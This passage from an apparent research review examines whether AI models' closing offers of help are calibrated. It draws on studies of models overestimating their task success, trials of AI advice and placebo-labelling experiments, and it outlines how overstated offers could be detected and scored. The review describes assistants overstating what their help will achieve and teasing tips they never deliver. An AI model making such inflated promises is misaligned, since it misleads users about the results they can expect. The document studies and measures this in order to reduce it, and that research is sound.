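Searching for bugs may have added real information to Gemini's and Claude's estimates. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed fixes and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57, and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64. Neither model's result is statistically significant by itself. The prompt is also hard to use for offers because it needs finished work to criticise. An assistant would have to do the job before offering it, and for a small job it might as well then hand over the result.

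### Results from later in 2026

Forecasts remained too high in later experiments. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models descriptions of tasks done by typing commands at a terminal, and asked each to forecast its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1. The models had not looked at any files, so their position was close to that of an assistant making an offer. Each model then attempted each task up to 32 times, so its forecast could be compared with a success rate instead of a single success or failure.

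On TBLite, the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The three models succeeded in about 73%, 55% and 42% of their attempts at TBLite tasks, which implies average forecasts of roughly 86%, 77% and 80%. Success rates therefore varied much more between models than forecasts did. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

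These figures suggest that a correction would carry over to harder tasks but not to other models. Tmax-9B's success rate fell from 55% on TBLite to about 32% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, yet its excess grew by only 2 points. A developer who had learned on TBLite to subtract 22 points would therefore have been nearly right on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But Qwen3.5-9B, which was trained further to produce Tmax-9B, needs a correction of 38 points. Developers would therefore have to measure the excess again after each substantial update.

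*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated buildings. The tasks ranged from simple gestures to sequences such as cleaning a stain with a mop and then sitting down. Before starting, each model listed which of the task's requirements it would meet and stated its confidence that the list was exactly right. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.14 to 0.55. Rescaling these confidence scores reduced the error to between 0.07 and 0.13 on tasks that had not been used to fit the rescaling.

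For predictions made before the work began, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, much higher than in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The newer models aren't necessarily better at predicting their own success, because tasks are easier to rank when some require only a wave and others a long series of chores. Some of the overconfidence may also be excusable, since the simulator introduced mishaps in about half the runs, such as making the robot drop what it was holding. GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest calibration error but the second-lowest AUROC, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest calibration error but the second-highest AUROC. Rescaling reduced DeepSeek's error from 0.55 to 0.13, so a user with access to the rescaled predictions could have found DeepSeek's more useful than GPT-6.1 Terra's, even though DeepSeek had looked less trustworthy.

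In all these experiments the researchers picked the tasks, but an assistant picks its own offers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, came closer to that situation by asking GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, which implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled 9 (10%).

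The model settled 9 of the 87 problems with new theorems and counterexamples. This is a considerable achievement, and an offer to try the problems would have been worth accepting, but an offer to solve them would have been badly overstated. The model's forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%), so a mathematician could sensibly have used the forecasts to decide where to start. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof.

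Open conjectures are exceptionally hard, so a gap of 51 points says little about everyday offers. But choosing one's own tasks can produce overconfidence by itself. Suppose an assistant considers 100 possible offers. Fifty have an 80% chance of success and fifty have a 20% chance, and the assistant misjudges one in five of each kind. It then rates 40 good offers and 10 bad ones at 80%. Over all 100, its average forecast is 50%, which is exactly right. But if it makes only the offers it rates at 80%, they succeed

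$$\frac{40 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.2}{50} = 68\%$$

of the time. The inflation gap is 12 points, although the assistant has no general tendency towards optimism. To correct for this, a developer would have to fit the rescaling to offers that the assistant actually chose to make.

### Models are not optimistic about everything

Models tend to overestimate how long their work will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three models to forecast their running time on 222 tasks and then timed them. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast was too long on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's on 63%. Sol typically overestimated by a factor of three. An assistant that offers to have something ready in fifteen minutes may therefore finish sooner than it said and still have overstated what the result would achieve.

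Some recent models also underrate their general ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes quick experiments in which Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of overall capability. Variengien suggests that models' ideas about themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from their own performance. This is consistent with the results on particular tasks, because a model can underestimate its overall ability and still expect a particular bug to be easy to fix.

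Models also do not reliably favour their own work. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that when five models forecast how much proposed changes would improve a small machine-learning system, they were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. They also underestimated the size of large changes. In a comparison using 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own fixes 23 points above Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's higher. Self-preference is therefore a poor explanation for the overconfidence, which appeared regardless of which model had written the fix.

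### Where better ranking could come from

To rank tasks better, an assistant needs more information or must make better use of what it has. Some of that information may be present in the model's internal activity but not reflected in its stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested a method that reads the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter coding model. The method distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the programming language. Rescaled token probabilities, which are based on the probability the model assigns to each word it writes, scored 0.56 to 0.63.

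Training on outcomes can also help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that a small agent whose confidence had predicted success at close to chance level learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. Recognising which tasks it will fail is the more useful skill when an assistant offers help, because there is no attempt to judge yet.

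Training an assistant to predict its own success may not help much on tasks unlike those it trained on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering. On questions like those in training, the predictions followed the models' true accuracy. In other domains, they followed how consistently a model gave the same answer, so a model that always made the same mistake would be confident in it. If offers work the same way, an assistant trained on programming outcomes could be well calibrated about bug fixes and still promise too much when it offers to plan a wedding.

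### From a percentage to a closing line

In nearly all these experiments, the model was asked for a probability, often with a warning to think carefully, whereas an assistant that writes "Want me to fix that for you?" hasn't been asked for one. A model that would state 70% if asked might still write "I can fix this", or it might write "I could take a look", which promises very little. In the contract experiment, the models' stated probabilities predicted their choices, which gives some reason to expect that they would also be related to how the models word their offers. But deciding whether to accept a contract is quite different from wording an offer, and rescaling a stated percentage won't change the wording unless the wording depends on that percentage.

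The size of the gaps probably doesn't carry over to ordinary offers either. Researchers choose benchmarks that models often fail, because they learn little from a test that every model passes. Most closing offers are for a table, a summary or a draft. If an assistant delivers these 98% of the time, it can't overestimate its delivery rate by more than 2 percentage points. The results apply best to offers of difficult work, such as repairing a large program or completing a long series of steps on a website.

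A model could also forecast its own coding perfectly without knowing how often a headache routine stops the pain.

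## How well does an assistant's advice work, and can a model forecast that?

An offer of advice is accurate only if its wording matches how often the advice works for people who try it. Researchers have measured what people gain from AI advice and tested whether models can forecast the effects of payments, messages and other interventions. This work gives a rough idea of what an assistant could accurately promise and whether a model could forecast how well its advice will work, though none of it concerns closing offers.

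### What people gained from following advice

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2025 trial in which 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about a hobby or interest. The researchers gave GPT-4o different instructions for each of the eight groups, covering every combination of whether to stress safety, ask for concrete actions and include the participant's personal details. Participants answered questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life before the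 conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Including personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

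Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the advice had no detectable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. About 6 to 8% of participants got markedly worse on short tests of depression or anxiety. This share was similar in every group, so the advice did not seem to have harmed a subset of people in a way the average would miss.

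People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 at the follow-up. The difference was 0.17 in the hobby group, so the 0.11 isn't good evidence that the advice worked. Followers also rated the advice as more helpful than non-followers did, by about one point on a five-point scale, and this difference was the same for personal problems and hobbies. People who follow advice may already have been readier to change, or may be more inclined to report good news. Following almost any reasonable suggestion may also do people some good. A company that compared users who followed its assistant's advice with users who didn't could therefore find an impressive benefit even if the advice was no better than a conversation about hobbies.

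Some of the tips may have been very good despite this average. The upper end of the interval is a gain of 0.04 over the hobby group. If the advice harmed nobody and helped one person in ten, those people could have gained up to 0.4 each, several times the difference between followers and non-followers. If it helped half the group, those people could have gained at most 0.08 each. GPT-4o may therefore have given a few people excellent advice, but it could not accurately have told a typical user "this will make you much happier".

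Well-being is also a poor measure of how well many tips work. Somebody who asks how to prepare for a job interview mainly wants the job, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants solved the problem they wanted help with. A tip could double the chance of a good interview and hardly change a well-being score that also covers sleep and physical symptoms.

The trial also can't detect a benefit that both kinds of conversation share, because every participant talked to GPT-4o, which gave advice about hobbies too. There probably wasn't a large shared benefit, since well-being returned to roughly its starting level in both groups. Participants had only one conversation each, and they self-reported whether they had followed the advice.

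### Personalised advice

Assistants often describe what they offer as tailored to the user ("a plan built around your situation"), which implies that it will work better than general advice. Luettgau and colleagues found some support for this: at the follow-up, people scored 0.05 higher on well-being if GPT-4o had received their details than if it hadn't. But they scored no higher than the hobby group, so tailoring seems to slightly improve advice that has little effect on average.

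Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied personalisation over a longer period in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. For one group, the model had no personal information; for another, it had summaries of their earlier conversations; and for the third, it had a profile based on a long survey. Over the five days, all three groups rated the model as increasingly useful and competent, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation didn't speed up the rise in perceived usefulness.

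After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice than the group without personalisation, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. In the group that used summaries, the model's memory can't have caused this difference, because there were no earlier conversations to summarise. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions for personalising replies may have caused it.

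Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether the advice improved anyone's relationships. The ratings may have risen because the advice was good, or only because people got used to the model. Users who grow more confident in an assistant without finding out how well its advice works are unlikely to discount an overstated offer.

### Better than what?

How much benefit an assistant can claim for its help depends on what the user would otherwise do. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a trial in which 323 people set goals with a chatbot, with a written questionnaire that prompted similar reflection, or with neither. Two weeks later, the chatbot group had made 0.33 standard deviations more progress than the group with neither. It was only 0.08 standard deviations ahead of the questionnaire group, a difference that could easily be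 due to chance.

One can turn such a difference $d$ into the probability that a random person from the first group did better than a random person from the second, where 50% means no difference. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this probability is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A chatbot user would do better than someone with no support about 59% of the time, and better than someone with the questionnaire about 52% of the time. An assistant could fairly say that working through a goal tends to help a little, but it would have little basis for saying that doing so in conversation works better than writing the answers down.

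A trial of a purpose-built app had a more favourable result than the GPT-4o trial, but an easier comparison. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 486 American students either Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests short well-being exercises, or a place on a waiting list. After six weeks, the app group reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations, and did somewhat better on loneliness, belonging and resilience. Depression, anxiety and stress did not measurably change. Several of the positive results were barely statistically significant. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

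Students on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, so some of the benefit may come from feeling supported. GPT-4o's advice might also have looked better if Luettgau and colleagues had compared it with a waiting list. When asked about using Flourish, 58% of the students described an improvement in their overall well-being. This figure doesn't measure Flourish's added benefit, because some of those students would have felt better by the end of the term anyway.

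### Forecasting an effect from a study plan

These trials suggest that accurate offers of personal advice would usually have to be modest. An assistant can't run a trial before each offer, but it might be able to forecast the result of one. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested this kind of forecasting on study plans that economists had registered publicly before reporting their results. A model received a plan and a precise question, such as how much a new pricing scheme would change the share of visitors who bought something, and gave its best estimate and a range. The models had no web access, and Vivalt used only papers whose results first appeared after the model's training data ended.

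The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, was eligible for 862 of them, from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. Forecasting each effect from the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 and an average error of 0.122. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the average of the other papers and 0.040 for always forecasting no effect.

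These errors are small enough for the forecasts to be useful. In the invented headache example from the first section, 20% of headaches end without help and 30% end with the routine. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 20% rate is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2 percentage points and an error of 0.098 is about 4. A forecast that accurate could distinguish a routine that adds 10 points from one that adds 50.

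The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also reasonably accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75 to 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, the oldest, contained it 65% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so a model could use the width of its range to decide when to word an offer cautiously. These estimates were better calibrated than most of the forecasts of coding success in the previous section, where models were too optimistic about their own work.

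Forecasts may be worse for everyday offers, for several reasons. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions but could match only some to a suitable result, and the well-documented studies that remained may be the easiest to forecast. Economists also seldom test advice such as breathing exercises or hair tips. A study plan specifies who will take part, what they will do and when the researchers will measure the outcome, whereas "a 5-minute routine" gives almost none of this detail. Models tended to forecast better from longer plans, although studies with long plans may differ in other ways.

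Even with a perfect forecast of the average effect, an assistant would need to know how many people recover without help before it could state a success rate, because the average effect is only the benefit that the help adds. It would need further information about the user to say whether their chances are better or worse than average.

### Forecasting by simulating people

Researchers can ask a model to play the participants instead of asking it for the effect directly. The model reads a description of a person and any treatment they received, then gives that person's answer or decision. The researchers repeat this for many people, with and without the treatment, and estimate the effect as the difference between the two averages.

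Simulation can go wrong even when each average looks realistic. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the true success rates with and without the help, so that the added benefit is $\tau = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. If the simulated rates miss by $b_1$ and $b_0$, the simulated benefit is

$$\hat{\tau} = (\mu_1 + b_1) - (\mu_0 + b_0) = \tau + (b_1 - b_0)$$

The benefit is the difference between the two headache rates, so errors in the rates add up when they are in opposite directions, although equal errors in the same direction cancel out. If a simulation puts the rates at 35% and 15% instead of 30% and 20%, each rate is 5 points out, but the apparent benefit is 20 points instead of 10.

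Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as people's pooled forecasts did, but they were systematically too large. An assistant with this pattern would rank two remedies correctly but overstate how well both work. If the excess were stable, a developer could use past outcomes to shrink the forecasts, much as rescaling corrected the coding forecasts.

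*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports a problem that is harder to solve. The study used LLMs to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a real experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as good as two standard regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the LLMs' estimates of the treatment effects, or how much each approach changed people's answers, were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

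Making the simulated people more realistic often made the estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models answers from similar respondents, the simulated individual answers became more accurate overall, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44. A developer who chose the prompt with the most accurate individual answers would therefore usually have got worse estimates of the effects.

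The errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between belief about climate change and action was only 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 among those that GPT-4o-mini simulated, so the simulated people acted more consistently on their beliefs. If a model makes the same mistake about advice, it will overestimate how many users carry out a routine that appeals to them. However, all three models in this experiment were small and had been superseded by 2026.

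In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested models against two trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, that had used official records to see who got vaccinated against COVID-19. Without data from the trial itself, the models' predicted vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points in the part of the trial used for testing. Four models that the researchers had trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

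The researchers then trained the models on a fifth of the participants in each trial. The simulated vaccination rates became much more realistic, but the models mostly reproduced the effects in that small sample, including its chance errors. In Sweden, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, while forecasting no effect for every treatment gave an error of 2.3. The trials were too noisy to show whether the models had learned anything about the effects.

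In Sweden, these models partly predicted who would get vaccinated. Their probabilities were well calibrated, and their squared error (Brier score) was 15 to 17% lower than that of a forecast based only on the group's vaccination rate. They missed the effect of the payment, but this hardly affected their score. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a 5-point treatment effect changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. Most of the models' skill came from questions about attitudes to vaccines, and a simple regression on four such questions did about as well.

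The same could happen with offers. A developer could train an assistant until its stated success rates were well calibrated, and the assistant might have learned mainly to predict which users would succeed anyway. A good Brier score would not show whether the assistant could estimate how much its help added. To test that, the developer needs outcomes for similar people who didn't get the help.

Simulations can also produce effects where none exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison covering 156 published experiments. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. One likely reason is that simulated people vary less than real ones, so a small difference between groups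 more easily reaches significance. A useless tip could easily appear to work in a simulation, which matters if developers use simulated outcomes to train assistants, as a later section discusses.

None of these studies tried both simulation and direct forecasting with the same model on the same trials, and GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the models that Li and Ji or Batistoni and colleagues used, so the results don't establish that developers should ask for effects directly. Some evidence suggests that newer models won't automatically be better at simulation. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a study using experiments with about 208,000 participants, in which the training that makes models helpful also made them worse at mimicking people, increasingly so in newer generations. Direct forecasts seem to be improving. On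 the 862 most recent questions, Vivalt measured a mean squared error of 0.030 for GPT-5.1 and 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Published effects are often too large

A model may overestimate an intervention's effect even when it draws on published research. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people and included every trial the two units had run, successful or not.

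Suppose an assistant offers to write a reminder that will "get more people to sign up". Based on the journal results, the reminder would bring in one extra person for every 11 or 12 who received it, compared with one for about every 71 based on the nudge units' results. Even at the lower rate, the reminder may be worth sending because it costs almost nothing, but an organiser with a mailing list of 50 people should expect at most one extra sign-up.

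DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials. Suppose a nudge truly adds 1.4 points and a small trial measures the effect with a standard error of 4 points. The estimate is statistically significant and positive only if it exceeds 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 points. If journals print only significant positive results, every published estimate of this nudge will be more than five times the true effect, even if every trial was run correctly. Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudges that the two groups tested, so dividing every published effect by six would not be a sound correction.

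People forecasting research results also overestimated effects on average in *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects. The forecasts came from a website where researchers invite predictions before announcing their findings. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. If an assistant learned how confident to sound from experts' writing, its confidence could therefore be a poor indicator of its accuracy.

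The working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) reports that most forecasters overestimated what the nudge units had achieved, while nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated. A plausible explanation is that practitioners regularly see failed trials, which journals seldom publish. Assistants give far more advice than any nudge unit, but usually don't learn whether it worked.

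Vivalt's direct forecasts are not inflated to the degree seen in the nudge literature. When GPT-6 Astra forecast an effect 0.10 standard deviations larger for one question than for another, the reported effect was about 0.09 larger on average, so the model exaggerated the differences only slightly. Models can evidently make realistic forecasts when someone asks for a number and supplies a detailed plan. Nobody seems to have tested whether they are as realistic when they make offers such as "I can write you a reminder that people won't ignore."

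### When the promise itself changes the result

Expectation may itself relieve pain, so a modest offer such as "this helps about three people in ten" could make a routine less effective. A migraine experiment gives this objection some support. In *Altered Placebo and Drug Labeling Changes the Outcome of Episodic Migraine Attacks*, Kam-Hansen, Jakubowski and colleagues (2014) gave 66 patients six pills each, one per attack. Three of the pills contained rizatriptan, a migraine drug sold as Maxalt, and three were placebos. The patients took each kind once from an envelope marked "placebo", once from one marked "Maxalt or placebo" and once from one marked "Maxalt", in random order.

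Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10. The average was between 5.5 and 5.9 when they took the pill, and two hours later it was as follows.

| Label on the envelope | Dummy pill | Rizatriptan |
|---|---|---|
| "Placebo" | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| "Maxalt or placebo" | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| "Maxalt" | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Patients got less relief when told that a pill was a placebo than when told it was the drug, but telling them it might be either did not reduce their relief. Averaged over both pills, pain fell by 26.1% with the "placebo" label, 39.5% with "Maxalt", and 40.1% with "Maxalt or placebo". An assistant may therefore be able to admit uncertainty without losing much of the benefit people get from expecting its help to work.

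The experiment is only loosely comparable to an assistant's offers of help. The envelope labels named the pill but didn't say how often it worked, and "helps three people in ten" might sound more discouraging than "Maxalt or placebo". Kam-Hansen and colleagues didn't ask patients what they expected, because they feared the question would make patients suspicious. The experiment also depended on deceiving patients about some of the pills, so it is not a model for ordinary care.

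Expectation did much less to produce complete relief when the pills were dummies. Patients were free of pain two hours after taking 5.7% of the dummies marked "placebo" and 7.7% of those marked "Maxalt". With rizatriptan, the corresponding figures were 14.6% and about 32%, a large difference, although the overall effect of the labels on complete relief narrowly missed statistical significance. If a five-minute routine works only through expectation, the dummy results are the better guide to its effect, and they agree with the low placebo rates for migraine given in the first section.

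Each patient also left one attack untreated. Pain rose by 15.4% in those attacks but fell by 14.5% after pills that the researchers had labelled as placebos. This suggests that taking a pill can ease pain even when patients have been told it is a placebo. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the untreated attack always came first and started from a lower average pain score of 4.6, which left more room for the pain to get worse.

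Calibration still makes sense when wording affects the outcome, but the assistant can no longer look up a fixed success rate and report it. Let $s(q)$ be the success rate when the wording implies a probability $q$. The offer is calibrated when

$$s(q) = q$$

that is, when people who hear the promise succeed as often as it implies. As an invented example, suppose that $s(q) = 0.27 + 0.1q$ for the headache routine. An offer that implies 30% is calibrated, because $0.27 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.30$. An offer that implies 80% raises the success rate to 35%. The bolder wording ends 5 more headaches in every 100, but it overstates the success rate by 45 percentage points.

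That trade looks worse once you count the people for whom the routine fails, though some people would accept it for a harmless routine. With the bold offer, 65 users in 100 still have a headache after being led to expect relief, and some of them may have put off taking a painkiller. The extra 5 successes also depend on users believing the promise, and they will probably believe it less after a few failures.

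A confident offer may also work by persuading more people to try, so more than one forecast of success can be calibrated. Imagine an exercise plan that works for 70% of people who stick to it and for nobody else. If an assistant says that 7% of those who accept will succeed, perhaps only 10% stick to the plan, and 7% do succeed. If it says 56%, perhaps 80% stick to it, and 56% succeed. Both forecasts are calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer the lower one, and the higher one is clearly better for users.

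But extra persistence can't push the success rate above the rate among people who persist. Enthusiasm couldn't make an 80% promise true for this plan unless it also made the exercise itself work better. Persistence is also only worth encouraging if the advice helps. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 16 more people in every 100 followed advice about personal problems than followed advice about hobbies, and they ended up no happier on average.

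## How could overstated offers be detected and scored?

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark that compares what assistants promise in their offers with what the help achieves. But most of the parts for one exist in chatbot research, psychology and advertising law, and they combine into a five-step procedure. An evaluator extracts the offers from a set of conversations, then records the result promised in each, including its size, speed and scope. Readers state how likely success seems from the wording. The evaluator then finds a reference success rate, the best available estimate of how often the help works, and compares it with the readers' answers. Nobody seems to have tried the full procedure on real offers, so its reliability is unknown.

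### Finding offers and recording what they promise

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, built something close to the first step while studying the questions chatbots ask. They used four public collections of conversations, including one where people wrote the assistant's side. They applied simple rules to pick out possible questions and remove lookalikes such as quizzes and role-play dialogue. They then used GPT-5 mini to classify each question by type, based on the full reply and the user's previous message. One type, "engagement maintenance", covers lines such as "Would you like me to continue?"

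In a check on 300 examples, the model and human annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a candidate was a genuine question to the user. Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators did not check the engagement category separately. To detect overstated offers, the method would also need to include statements such as "If you want, I can give you a routine" and set aside questions such as "Would you like me to continue?", which promise nothing about results.

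*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for finding teasers, written for a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's replies. The instructions list cliffhangers, hints at future content and withholding information the assistant could give at once. The judge also looks for lines such as "I'm always here for you", and it answers only true or false. Its verdict could help find offers, but it can't show whether they are overstated, because a teaser can be accurate.

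Once an offer is found, one has to write down what would count as keeping its promise, preferably before anyone knows the outcome.

| Offer | Result | Size | Speed | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5-minute routine to stop a headache | No headache | Complete | Five minutes, or unstated | Any headache |
| Something that may ease a mild headache by tonight | Less pain | Partial | Hours | Mild headaches |
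| A foolproof method for fashion photography | Good photographs | Unstated | Unstated | Everyone |
| The same figures in a table | A table | Complete | At once | The user's figures |

The first row is ambiguous because five minutes could be how long the routine takes or how soon the headache ends. It is better for a grader to record both readings and ask readers which one they understood, because recording only one would settle the question before any reader had been asked.

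The delivery rate is much easier to measure than the success rate. A test program can answer "yes" to each offer and save what the assistant produces. This would show whether ChatGPT users are right that some teased tips never appear.

### Turning words into probabilities

Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on words such as "likely" for more than half a century. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), a review by Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement on most of them. The notable exception was "possible", which some people took to mean a chance near zero and others near 50%, so its average of about 37% matches few people's understanding of the word.

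The average probabilities people assign to opposite words don't add up to 100%. Those for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%. If readers subtract the probability they assign to "unlikely" from 100%, "unlikely to fail" implies a success rate 15 percentage points higher than "likely to work". An assistant could therefore inflate an offer just by describing the chance of failure instead of the chance of success.

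*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier studies into a table of values for 115 expressions of likelihood. Each value averages about 336 human ratings, with "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. When a reply contains several such expressions, Duan and colleagues average their values, because earlier research found that listeners do roughly the same. Averaging would work poorly for an offer like "this will definitely help and could possibly end the headache", where "definitely" and "possibly" describe different results.

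A table of probability words can't score an offer like "a routine to stop a headache", which contains none. Scoring such offers requires asking readers how they interpret them. A sensible question would be "If 100 people with this headache do the routine, how many will be free of pain an hour later?", which specifies the group, the result and the deadline. But the question could also suggest a deadline to readers who hadn't inferred one, so they should first describe in their own words what the assistant is offering.

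Advertising researchers call this kind of experiment a copy test. Hastak and Murphy's *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (2012) describes one commissioned by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising. Some people saw an advertisement for windows "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills, while others saw the same claim without "up to". Consumerist's *Nearly Half Of Consumers Fooled By "Up To" Claims In Advertisements* (2012) reports that 45.6% of those who saw "up to" thought the advertisement promised savings of 47%, compared with 58.3% of those who saw the claim without it.

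The second group provides a baseline for the first figure. Even when the advertisement flatly promised 47%, more than four people in ten did not report that promise, so a test of offers can't expect everyone to notice an explicit claim. Adding "up to" lowered the share who reported it by about 13 points, or roughly a fifth. The FTC's summary of Hastak and Murphy's results emphasises the many people who are likely to expect the maximum saving despite the qualifier.

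Hastak and Murphy asked both what the advertisement communicated and what people believed. The answers can differ for offers as well. A sceptical user may understand that "instant migraine hack" promises near-certain relief but expect only a 20% chance of it. The user's interpretation measures what the wording promises, while their expectation better predicts how disappointed they will be, so a developer would benefit from collecting both.

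### How the FTC judges implied claims

Regulators have judged implied promises for much longer than AI researchers have. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC presumes that claims about health or how well a product works affect those choices, so an offer to stop a headache would easily meet that condition.

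The FTC judges an advertisement by the "net impression" of the whole, so readers in a test of offers should see the full reply. A closing offer to stop a headache with breathing exercises means less after three paragraphs explaining that they seldom work. But the FTC also warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may glance only at the headline. Users might similarly focus on an assistant's closing line, since that is where they have a decision to make, so test readers should see the reply as users do, without instructions to study it.

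Sellers aren't liable for unreasonable misreadings of an advertisement. The FTC's example is the few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* applies the same idea to disclaimers, which are insufficient if "a significant minority" of consumers still take away a misleading claim.

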